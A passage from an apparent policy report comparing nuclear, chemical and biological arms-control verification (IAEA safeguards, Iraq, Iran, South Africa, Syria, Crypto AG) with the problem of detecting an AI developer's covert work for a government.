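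The inspectors then take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there now. If a plant began the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, received 2,000 and shipped 1,900, it should have 600 left. If the operator can find only 596, the agency calls the missing 4 kilograms "material unaccounted for".

Some material is nearly always unaccounted for, because instruments are imprecise and powder sticks to pipes. The IAEA's glossary puts the expected measurement error for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, which separates it from spent reactor fuel, at about 1% of the amount handled. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Suppose inspectors raise an alarm only for shortfalls that measurement error alone would produce less than 5% of the time. If someone took one significant quantity,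 8 kilograms, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if nobody had taken anything. Someone would have to take about 260 kilograms for the inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing it from the yearly balance alone.

The agency therefore adds other checks at such plants. It balances the plant's nuclear material accounts more often, installs its own instruments and monitors the exits. Inspectors also test individual items, chosen at random using the sampling rule from the previous section. Counting items and reading serial numbers will show that a fuel rod is missing, and a radiation detector can reveal a dummy rod. But if someone has removed 2% of the powder from each of many containers, inspectors will detect it only by weighing containers and sending samples to a laboratory. They do this for far fewer items, because it is slow and expensive.

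Inspectors leave seals and cameras behind to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what happened to an item between two visits. One traditional seal is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire threaded through a container's lid. Technicians photograph the random scratches inside each cap before issuing the seal and compare them with the photograph when an inspector brings it back. Anyone can cut the wire, but they cannot easily replace the seal with an identical one. The IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025, according to *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. If a seal breaks or a camera loses power, the inspectors have to measure the material again.

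How often inspectors return depends on the material. The IAEA (2025) describes its timeliness goals as performance targets for how often and how intensively it inspects. For fresh highly enriched uranium, the target is one check a month.

An auditor could balance some of an AI developer's accounts in a similar way. A payment should appear in the books of the payer, the bank and the company, and every chip the company has bought should be in a rack, in storage or on a sales invoice. Small projects could still go undetected within the margin of error. The auditor of a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue might ignore discrepancies below $100 million, and a government could buy a lot of secret engineering for less than that. This method cannot account for models at all, because removing plutonium from a store reduces the stock, while copying a model's weights leaves the stock unchanged.

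### Why inspectors missed Iraq's programme

In the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq about twice a year to check the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, and always found it there. Meanwhile, Iraq was building secret plants to enrich uranium it had never declared. These checks had a high probability of detecting diversion of declared fuel but almost no chance of detecting the secret programme. Because the programme took nothing from the declared stock, inspectors could not have discovered it by counting more carefully.

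Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors did not enter. When governments negotiated the standard comprehensive agreement in the early 1970s, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would learn their commercial secrets, so the agreement limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason to suspect the place, and it found none in Iraq's accounts.

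After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to let inspectors go wherever they wanted. Governments gave the inspectors intelligence, including a defector's account. In June 1991 inspectors chased a convoy of lorries and photographed parts of calutrons, electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme the following month. Few people had been looking for calutrons, because the United States had abandoned the method as inefficient after the Second World War.

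Iraq later disclosed a second plan, begun after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, to take the highly enriched fuel that the agency was monitoring and turn it into a bomb between two inspections. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and correctly found it in place, but their check could not rule out a diversion the next week, and only the war prevented one.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write that the safeguards regime largely missed Iraq's programme and that its discovery exposed gaps such as undeclared sites and foreign procurement. A developer could hide secret work in the same way, by keeping it apart from everything it declares. If a state paid a separate company and supplied it with chips from the state's own stock, every contract the developer had declared would pass an audit. An auditor with access only to the developer's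 books would miss the useful traces, which would be the other company's chip orders and the engineers who had moved there.

### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples from the site suggested that North Korea had done so several times over several years. The agency asked to inspect two places where it thought North Korea was storing waste from the separation, and showed its board American satellite photographs of them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

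In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement. A state that adopts it must also declare every building on its nuclear sites, uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the research uses no nuclear material. The state must report research that it funds, authorises or controls, or that others carry out on its behalf. For some sensitive kinds of research, it must also make every reasonable effort to report private work in which it has no involvement.

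Requiring states to declare nuclear research is the closest that nuclear inspection comes to checking for a company's secret work for a government. It makes the state answerable for its contractors, and it covers research before anyone has produced anything dangerous. However, it relies on paper records. Inspectors can check a declaration against budgets, publications and staff lists, but if the state leaves a contractor out, they have no declaration to check.

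The protocol also lets inspectors visit any building on a declared nuclear site to check for undeclared activity, and other places to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They usually have to give 24 hours' notice, but two hours or less is enough if they are already at the site. The state may cover commercially sensitive equipment as long as it lets them answer the question in some other way. The protocol forbids the agency to verify the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors have to choose which of the listed places to visit.

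Once inside a site, inspectors can take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths. A laboratory can then find uranium particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across and measure how enriched they are. These particles are very hard to remove. In 2025, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that inspectors had found man-made uranium at three undeclared places in Iran, even though Iran had tried to sanitise them. But inspectors cannot tell from a particle alone who brought it or why. When they found highly enriched particles in Iran earlier, Iran said its imported centrifuge parts had arrived contaminated, and the agency's tests broadly supported this.

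A company's work on AI leaves no physical trace comparable to the uranium particles that inspectors look for on walls. Backups, access logs and emails can survive an attempt to delete a project, but they are stored on machines that the parties control, and a careful administrator can erase them more thoroughly than a cleaner can remove uranium. The nearest equivalent may be the model itself, because a model trained on military documents may reveal some of their contents when questioned, if the tester can reach the right copy.

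The agency also buys commercial satellite images, more than 2,800 of them in 2025 according to Xinhua. These can reveal a new building, a cooling system or unusual traffic. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) records that in February 2026 the agency told Iran it had seen vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and asked for access. Iran replied that the site had come under illegal attack. The images gave the agency a good reason to ask, but they could not show what the vehicles were carrying. Images of a developer's data centre would have the same limitation, and if the developer ran the secret work on machines it already had, there would be no new building to photograph.

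The agency combines these sources in an evaluation of the state as a whole. Its analysts work out how the state could obtain material for a bomb and what each route would require. They then compare the state's declarations with inspection results, images, trade data, scientific publications and intelligence from other governments. A state that mines more uranium than its reactors need, or buys special steel for no declared purpose, will have to explain why. Missing information can also be a clue, as in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the Americans were working on a bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

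This sort of evaluation would suit a search for covert collaboration better than any single inspection, because it draws on records that the suspects do not hold. The EU supports the approach as a way to make safeguards more efficient and effective, but Russia and some other states objected that evaluating whole states would let the agency treat them unequally and rely on intelligence from their rivals. That objection would be at least as strong if a panel used one government's intelligence to judge another country's AI company.

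Allison and Herzog also note that detection tends to improve in jumps after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol, and the discovery of the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan led to better analysis of trade and shipping data. If they are right, inspectors are usually best equipped to detect the methods used in the previous case. Nobody has yet exposed a covert AI collaboration that investigators could learn from.

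### The broader conclusion

The IAEA draws the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", only for states that have both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. According to the EU, the IAEA drew it for 75 states in its Safeguards Statement for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements. The number was also 75 the year before, when Morocco received the conclusion for the first time, about thirteen years after its protocol came into force.

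The agency makes weaker statements about states where it can do less.

| What the agency has | What it concludes if it finds nothing wrong |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation incomplete | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
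| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Agreement covering listed items only (India, Israel, Pakistan) | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary agreement with one of the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises | Material under safeguards in the selected plants remained in peaceful activities |

The agency draws a conclusion about "all nuclear material" only for states where it has seriously looked for hidden activity, and limits its conclusion to "declared nuclear material" where it has mostly checked a list. In 1990, it could truthfully have said that Iraq's declared material remained in peaceful activities, even though Iraq was secretly pursuing nuclear weapons.

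The IAEA has barely looked for undeclared activity in some countries. States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol. Under the original version, they do not have to send an initial report and the agency cannot carry out inspections. Most of these states probably have nothing to hide, but the IAEA says that these limits significantly affect its ability to draw a sound yearly conclusion about them.

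The broader conclusion is weaker than it sounds. It is based on evaluators seeing no sign of undeclared activity, but the agency gives no probability that they would have noticed a hidden plant, so readers cannot tell how much less they should suspect one. The conclusion covers one year, and the agency has to reach it again for the next.

Inspections also mainly cover nuclear material, not all the work a state might do towards a bomb. A team could calculate the shape of an explosive charge, or test one with ordinary metal in place of uranium, without using any nuclear material. Allison and Herzog point out that building the weapon itself is hard to observe because it can be done in small laboratories, whereas enriching uranium needs large plants or produces detectable emissions. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material, which every bomb needs. Much of what an AI developer could do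 secretly for a state is closer to the design work. A few engineers could adapt an existing model on ordinary computers, without any scarce material for inspectors to track.

Governments naturally describe the conclusion in the most favourable terms. Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reports for the Emirati newspaper Gulf News that the UAE has secured the agency's "highest nuclear safeguards assurance" for a fourth year. That description is fair because the agency has no stronger finding, but a reader could mistake it for certainty. An AI company that passed the strictest available audit would have the same incentive to advertise it this way.

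### Iran after the loss of continuity of knowledge

The agency has had to describe what it knows about Iran after losing most of its access there. Inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily until June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites later that year, but the two countries attacked again in February 2026. As of June 2026, the agency had recently visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, out of the 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location that Iran has declared.

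The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025, when it lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this more highly enriched material, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's information and the plants' past operating records. The 440.9 kilograms contain up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency reports that it cannot provide any information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts".

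Inspectors can also be unable to check a site that a state has declared. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors had never visited, and the International Atomic Energy Agency does not know exactly where it is.

*Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the Singapore newspaper The Business Times' version of a Bloomberg story, reports that Grossi wrote in November 2026 that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. He was not accusing Iran of diversion. Because no search took place, his statement is not evidence for or against it.

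The agency also says it cannot give "credible assurance" that Iran has no undeclared material or activities until Iran resumes applying its Additional Protocol, which it has not done since February 2021. This problem predates the war and would remain even if Iran let inspectors back into every declared site.

The agency judges sites in a country separately when its evidence differs between them. In its yearly assessment for 2025, it concluded that the declared material at Iran's undamaged sites remained in peaceful activities, but it drew no conclusion about the material at the damaged ones, according to *مصير مجهول لليوريانوم*, an article on the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad. An auditor who had examined two of a developer's five data centres could likewise report findings for those two and draw no conclusion about the other three, instead of saying vaguely that there were no major concerns.

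The agency's board went further than its inspectors in June 2025, just before the first attacks, when it found Iran in breach of its agreement for repeatedly failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. In September 2026 it referred Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The board could do this without proof of a weapons programme because Iran has a legal duty to cooperate. A developer with no comparable duty could turn an auditor away without penalty, and the auditor could report only the refusal.

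A refusal reveals less if an innocent party would also refuse. Iran told the agency that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their strikes. A state with no secret programme might also hesitate to show inspectors where its uranium is if it expected the information to help someone bomb it. Iran's refusal is therefore weaker evidence of diversion than it would be in peacetime, though it may be stronger evidence that Iran still has material worth protecting.

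Inspectors could recover some of their lost knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme more easily than the rest. If they return and measure 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and the other quantities are also as expected, they will have good grounds for thinking that nobody took any, because it would be hard to replace unnoticed. They have no such starting figure for centrifuges, because they have not had access to the workshops that make the parts since February 2021. Iran could accurately count the centrifuges it shows them and still leave others out. Inspectors would need to reconstruct several years of production from purchase orders, payrolls and the memories of staff.

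An auditor who lost access to a developer for a year would have the same problem inspectors have with centrifuges. The auditor could recount the chips on returning, but the developer might have trained and handed over any number of models in the meantime, and only records the developer controls would show it.

Informers do not need the kind of access that inspectors do. The US State Department has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, according to The Business Times. Iran condemned the offer and suggested that it might tempt IAEA monitors to spy for Washington, and Grossi assured Iran that his inspectors would protect confidential information. The reward may well produce useful information, but it also gives Iran another argument for keeping inspectors out.

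### Challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons and sets up routine inspections of declared sites, including factories that belong to private companies. It also lets any member state demand an inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Its executive council can block a demanded inspection only if three quarters of the council's members vote against it within 12 hours.

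Inspectors can arrive as little as 12 hours after the accused state learns of the request. They can then watch the exits, but the state may negotiate over access and has up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country to let them inside the perimeter. During this time it may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. These delays matter less for chemicals than they would for data, because nerve agents break down into compounds that can remain in soil and concrete for years. Workers would struggle to remove them all in four and a half days, while an administrator could delete a project's files in an afternoon.

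No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The threat of one may have been enough to deter cheating, or governments may never have expected to use these inspections. They may also hold back because a request has to name a place, which may reveal how their spies learned about it. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish, and the accused may retaliate with a request of its own. Governments can also ask for clarification privately instead. Because any of these reasons could explain the lack of requests, it doesn't show how well the threat works.

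The guarantee of access is also in doubt. The US law that implements the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Other states could do the same, and a refusal on those grounds is easiest to justify at the sites where covert military work is most likely.

A right to challenge inspections for AI would have to cope with delays like the 108 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows before inspectors must be let into a site, and with the lack of physical residue from computing. Inspectors might find servers running at an address that a company had never declared, which would be useful evidence. If the work shared a declared data centre with commercial customers, they would need computing logs that someone had copied before the company learned of the visit. They could also interview staff, who may remember work after its records have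 been deleted.

### Monitoring a factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took a narrower approach, banning US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles' first stages looked alike from the outside, so the Americans could not tell from satellite images which missile was leaving the factory.

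The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk and the Soviets to a rocket-motor plant at Magna in Utah. Without entering the factories, the inspectors checked vehicles and containers large enough to carry a banned missile, and could have a missile canister opened up to eight times a year. The Americans also installed an X-ray machine at Votkinsk to look inside the canisters. Monitoring under the treaty ended in 2001, although another arms treaty kept Americans at Votkinsk until 2009.

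Portal monitoring (checking what passes through a gate) requires little access. If every large object has to leave a factory through one gate and inspectors check them all, the detection probability for that factory is close to 100%, and inspectors don't need to sample or estimate the operator's honesty. The inspectors only had to check objects at least as large as a missile stage, so they could ignore nearly everything the workers carried out.

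The result applies to only one factory. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty over the alleged violation. Russia denied the accusation. A different manufacturer made the disputed missile, so the inspectors at Votkinsk would not have seen it even if they had still been there.

Inspectors at the gates of a developer's building could count the racks of chips going in and out, which might reveal that the developer was supplying hardware to an army. This would not detect the supply of a model, because the weights of a system with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a drive that an employee can carry in a pocket. The weights can also leave through a network cable, which is probably the most important route to monitor. Inspectors who recorded how much data left the building might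 notice a large transfer, but a company that serves millions of customers sends out a great deal of data every day. A government could also send questions to a model on the company's own servers, and would then never need a copy.

### The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but provides for no inspections. Members are supposed to send each other yearly reports on matters such as their high-security laboratories, but many do not. A state that suspects another can call for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Russia did both in 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation; only Russia and China voted in favour.

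Part of the reason for the gap is technical. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare biological weapons with missiles in silos. Silos are large, immobile and easy to recognize. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may stand in a factory full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. An inspector would therefore have to look more closely than at a silo and would still learn less, and the factory's owner would risk more by letting the inspector in.

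Politics also played a part. States negotiated over an inspection protocol from 1995 to 2001, and Daley lists commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls among the disputes that defeated it. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would still expose American biodefence work and company secrets. Supporters replied that imperfect inspections would make cheating harder. Both could be right, which makes a weak inspection regime hard to defend. The burden falls on honest members with valuable secrets, and the benefits depend on a detection probability that nobody can estimate.

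The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then built a huge secret weapons programme. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed civilian vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat is probably the closest precedent in weapons control for a developer working covertly with a state, although the state owned it. The cover was effective because Biopreparat did real civilian work, with the same sort of staff and equipment that weapons needed.

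Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, such as chambers for testing explosive dispersal, but their hosts denied any weapons work. The visitors left more suspicious but without proof. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that Russia had inherited an illegal programme.

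AI work for a state resembles the fermenter more than the silo, because the same equipment has both civilian and military uses. Daley notes that a cluster of chips is large, uses a lot of power and is fairly easy to find, but that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who visited it would not learn whom the computing was for. Even with Pasechnik to tell them what to look for, the British and American visitors could not confirm the Soviet biological weapons programme until the Russian government stopped lying about it.

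## Four past inquiries compared with what came out later

Investigators who find nothing seldom learn whether they missed something. Later events at least partly answered that question in four cases: South Africa's nuclear bombs, the stockpiles Iraq was thought to have before the 2003 invasion, Syria's chemical weapons, and Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. Crypto AG is probably the closest known parallel to an AI developer working secretly with a state.

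### South Africa

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and in October it sent the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that included a large stock of highly enriched uranium. It did not have to explain what the uranium had been for. Foreign observers guessed, correctly, that it came from a weapons programme, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the list was complete.

To do this, the inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had ever made. The uranium came from a pilot plant that had run without international inspection and closed in 1990. The standard agreement requires operators to keep records for only five years, but many of this plant's records went back to the mid-1970s. The operator, the state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation, offered some of them. The inspectors considered these insufficient and obtained more, including records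 of electricity consumption since 1980, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992).

The team tried to balance the plant's uranium-235, nearly all of which should have ended up in the enriched product or the leftover depleted uranium. The operator had measured the product carefully but not the depleted uranium, which it thought had little value. Because there is so much depleted uranium, a small error in measuring it can hide a lot of bomb material. If a plant leaves 500 tonnes and records its uranium-235 content as 0.40% when it is really 0.35%, the plant has put 250 kilograms more uranium-235 into its product than its records show, which is ten significant quantities. One outside calculation found an uncertainty of 256 kilograms in South Africa's output. The team's own balance for the plant showed a discrepancy.

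The team also estimated what the plant could have produced, using thousands of operating records that showed when each part of the plant was running and how much uranium the process gas lost in chemical reactions. To hide extra production, South Africa would have had to falsify fifteen years of electricity readings, shutdown logs and transfer records so that they all agreed. By September 1993 the team had reduced the discrepancy to a level that ordinary errors could explain. The team thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could not have made much more than South Africa had declared.

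A year earlier, with the discrepancy still unresolved, the agency had reported "no evidence" that the list of facilities or material was incomplete. Its inspectors had already asked to see Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari desert where South Africa had sunk two shafts for nuclear tests in the 1970s. They saw a corrugated metal building with a large concrete ramp, which their hosts said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. They took samples and found no evidence of a nuclear test there.

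On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and parts of a seventh, and had dismantled them. As far as anyone has shown, the agency's 1992 findings were nevertheless true. Nobody had set off a device at Vastrap. Technicians had melted down the uranium from the bombs and returned it by 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement came into force, so it was on the list. The agency's findings covered material and installations, not past weapons. An AI company that ended a secret contract a week before an audit period began could pass the audit in the same way.

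On 17 March, de Klerk had ordered officials to destroy the weapons documents, and they finished the day before his speech. The agency's team, now with weapons experts, therefore had to reconstruct the programme from what was left. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the team interviewed the main staff and audited the transfers of highly enriched uranium between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the bombs. They compared the numbers on surviving components with logbooks of each weapon's construction and handwritten lists of dismantled parts. Nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first device. There were also no records of the natural and depleted uranium sent to the programme, because both organisations had treated it as ordinary metal.

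The team found "no indication to suggest" that any sensitive component remained usable, which the IAEA later described in a speech as "carefully drafted wording". The agency had accepted South Africa's account of its highly enriched uranium by September 1993 and finished checking the country's initial list by 1995. But the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that South Africa did not receive the broader conclusion until the IAEA's statement for 2010, nineteen years after it signed its agreement.

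The loss of the documents didn't prevent a conclusion, probably mainly because South Africa cooperated throughout. Inspectors could also measure the uranium. Kelley, the American weapons engineer who investigated the bombs for the agency, says in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that this work took about 30 person-days in the field, compared with hundreds of person-days for the uranium. He found that all of South Africa's declarations about weapons were true, as far as anyone could determine.

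The inspectors had agreed not to investigate who had supplied the programme from abroad. South Africa had been under sanctions, and naming its suppliers could have led to prosecutions. Kelley thinks this restriction was reasonable and did not get in the way, which seems right for the question of whether the bombs were gone. But an inquiry into covert collaboration would have looked for the foreign companies and experts who secretly helped South Africa, so this inspection would have been nearly useless for that purpose.

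Evidence kept disappearing after the inspection. The team recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining drawings and revealing components, and then the archive records after three months, because they could have helped someone else build a bomb. In the late 1990s the agency lost its own files on the daily work of the inspections, and when some turned up in 2008, staff shredded them, according to Kelley. AI investigators may face a similar choice over a secretly trained model with dangerous abilities. Deleting it would be the safe choice, but might destroy the best evidence of who ordered its training.

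### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Iraq had already admitted to large chemical and biological weapons programmes, and said that in 1991 it had secretly destroyed the weapons it had been hiding from inspectors. This may have been the worst way to disarm, because it broke Iraq's obligation to let inspectors supervise the destruction and left Iraq with few documents to show that it had happened.

UN inspectors led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix returned in November 2002 after four years' absence. By the time they left in March 2003, they had carried out more than 700 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which were new to inspectors. They found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range and a few empty chemical warheads, but no stockpiles. Blix said after the war that, of the sites Western intelligence services had suggested, his teams had found anything at only three, and never weapons of mass destruction.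 The inspectors learned more from visiting these sites than they would have from a random search, because the visits tested the accusers' best information.

The missing records concerned destruction. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991, but Blix told the Security Council that it had provided no convincing evidence of the destruction. An Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped fewer chemical bombs on Iran than it had claimed, which left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unexplained. Blix warned the Council against assuming that the agent still existed just because it was unaccounted for, but also against ruling this out. Iraq dug up fragments of bombs it said it had destroyed and named people who had taken part. It also proposed chemical tests of the soil where it said it had poured out the agents. These tests might have shown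 that agent was poured there, but it would have been hard to show how much.

The IAEA was more confident about nuclear weapons. In March 2003 it told the Security Council that it had found no evidence or plausible sign that Iraq had revived its programme. Its inspectors had an easier job because they had documented and dismantled Iraq's enrichment plants in the 1990s.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq later that month. The Iraq Survey Group, commissioned by the US defence secretary and the director of central intelligence, searched the country from May 2003 to September 2004, according to Duelfer's *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*. Duelfer, who led the group's later work, could use captured documents and question officials who no longer had to fear Saddam Hussein. The Arms Control Association's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports that he told the Senate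 in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war. Kelley writes that the group confirmed nearly all of the IAEA inspectors' findings that Iraq had no nuclear programme in 2002 and 2003.

Even the occupiers could not show that nothing was left. The Iraq Survey Group recovered a small number of chemical munitions from before 1991 and warned that more might turn up. Over the following years American soldiers found roughly 5,000 old chemical shells, warheads and bombs, as The New York Times reported in 2014. The group had also learned of undeclared laboratories where Iraqi intelligence tested poisons until 2003, mainly for its own operations, according to The Independent. RFE/RL quotes Duelfer as saying that he could not yet say definitively whether Iraq had moved any weapons material abroad before the war, though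 he judged that it had kept no stocks. His conclusion still holds because it was about stockpiles and active programmes, whereas a single old shell would have refuted a claim that Iraq had no chemical weapons at all.

### Why governments did not believe the inspectors

A US commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman reported in March 2005 that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The agencies had little information from inside Iraq, where the United States had no embassy, but the commission also found that they had discarded evidence they did have. Analysts accepted reports of illegal weapons at face value and dismissed contrary evidence as skilful Iraqi deception, according to a Washington Post passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Incompetently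 or Dishonestly, Iraq Evidence Was Skewed*.

It was reasonable to suspect deception, since Iraq had hidden an entire enrichment programme from inspectors before 1991. But a belief in skilful concealment can only be a reason to give an empty search little weight, not a reason for more suspicion. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that Iraq had stockpiles and thought that inspectors would have a 70% chance of finding them. When the inspectors found nothing, the analyst's confidence should have fallen to 73%. If the analyst thought that Iraqi concealment cut the inspectors' chances to 10%, it should have fallen only to 89%. The analyst also needs some evidence of concealment apart from the inspectors' failure to find anything.

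In July 2004, a British committee under the former cabinet secretary Lord Butler reported a tendency to overreact to earlier errors. British analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and afterwards worst-case estimates tended to lose their caveats and become the accepted view. The committee was also surprised that nobody had re-examined the quality of the intelligence in early 2003, when inspectors kept reporting that they had found little. An obvious remedy is to write down before a search which results would lower suspicion, and by how much.

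Iraq's behaviour is still in dispute. The Iraq Survey Group thought that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons, and many writers have concluded that he brought the suspicion on himself. Kelley disagrees, writing that Iraqi officials stated plainly in 2002 that the nuclear programme was over and worked hard to help the inspectors prove it. Both views may be partly right, because Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years before it cooperated, so its truthful denials in 2002 probably sounded much like its earlier false ones.

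### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the autumn of 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to respond with air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had taken the last of these out of the country by June 2014, and the OPCW later confirmed that the entire declared stock had been destroyed.

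The OPCW also set up a team in 2014 to check whether the declaration was accurate and complete. Its members interviewed Syrian officials, requested documents and took samples. Laboratories found traces connected with the nerve agents sarin and VX in samples from one military research site, and the declaration could not explain them. Syria said it had converted some 2,000 bombs designed for chemicals into ordinary ones and then used or destroyed them, but could not document this. It amended its declaration at least 17 times, including to add a plant for making the poison ricin. By the end of 2024 the team had resolved only seven of the 26 issues it had raised.

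Each amendment made the declaration more complete, but it also showed that the officials behind it had been willing to leave things out until someone asked. If an AI developer keeps disclosing more contracts when an auditor asks questions, the auditor should probably become more suspicious of the rest of the developer's declaration, even if each new contract is harmless.

Better evidence of what Syria had kept came from a later attack. In April 2017, nearly three years after the last declared chemicals had left the country, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. UN and OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government, partly because impurities in the sarin matched Syria's production method. Syria denied responsibility. A covert AI project may never lead to an event that reveals it. If a secretly adapted model helped an agency choose its targets, the attack sites would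 hold no physical trace of the model.

Syria could still hinder the investigators. It refused a visa to one of the team's experts, and its talks with the team stalled from 2021. That year it also reported that an air strike had destroyed two chlorine cylinders, evidence from a 2018 attack, at a different place from where inspectors had last examined them.

President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities invited in the OPCW, whose teams began work in March 2025. They visited undeclared sites, interviewed people who had worked in the programme and collected thousands of documents. The OPCW has estimated that more than 100 sites may have had some connection with chemical weapons, while Assad's government had declared fewer than thirty. These are places to check, and some may turn out to have had no connection. Israel bombed suspected weapons sites in the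 days after Assad fled, and the OPCW's director general warned that the strikes could destroy evidence. The team was clearly right that the declaration had gaps, but it may never find out how large some of them were.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. The company paid about $1 million for his release, then dismissed him. Bühler, who says he knew nothing of any rigging, began talking to former colleagues. In 1994 he and others told the Swiss media that foreign intelligence services had influenced the design of the machines. Crypto AG denied this and sued him, and they settled out of court.

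The Swiss federal police questioned people who had worked at the company, but found no proof of rigging and closed the case. The company could then point to an official inquiry that had found nothing. In December 1995 The Baltimore Sun reported that an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had attended a design meeting at the company in 1975. Many governments kept buying the machines anyway.

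In February 2020 The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on internal histories by the CIA and its German counterpart, the BND. The two agencies had secretly bought Crypto AG in 1970. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained the owner until 2018. They had supplied many customers with machines whose ciphers looked sound but took the agencies far less effort to break than they appeared to require.

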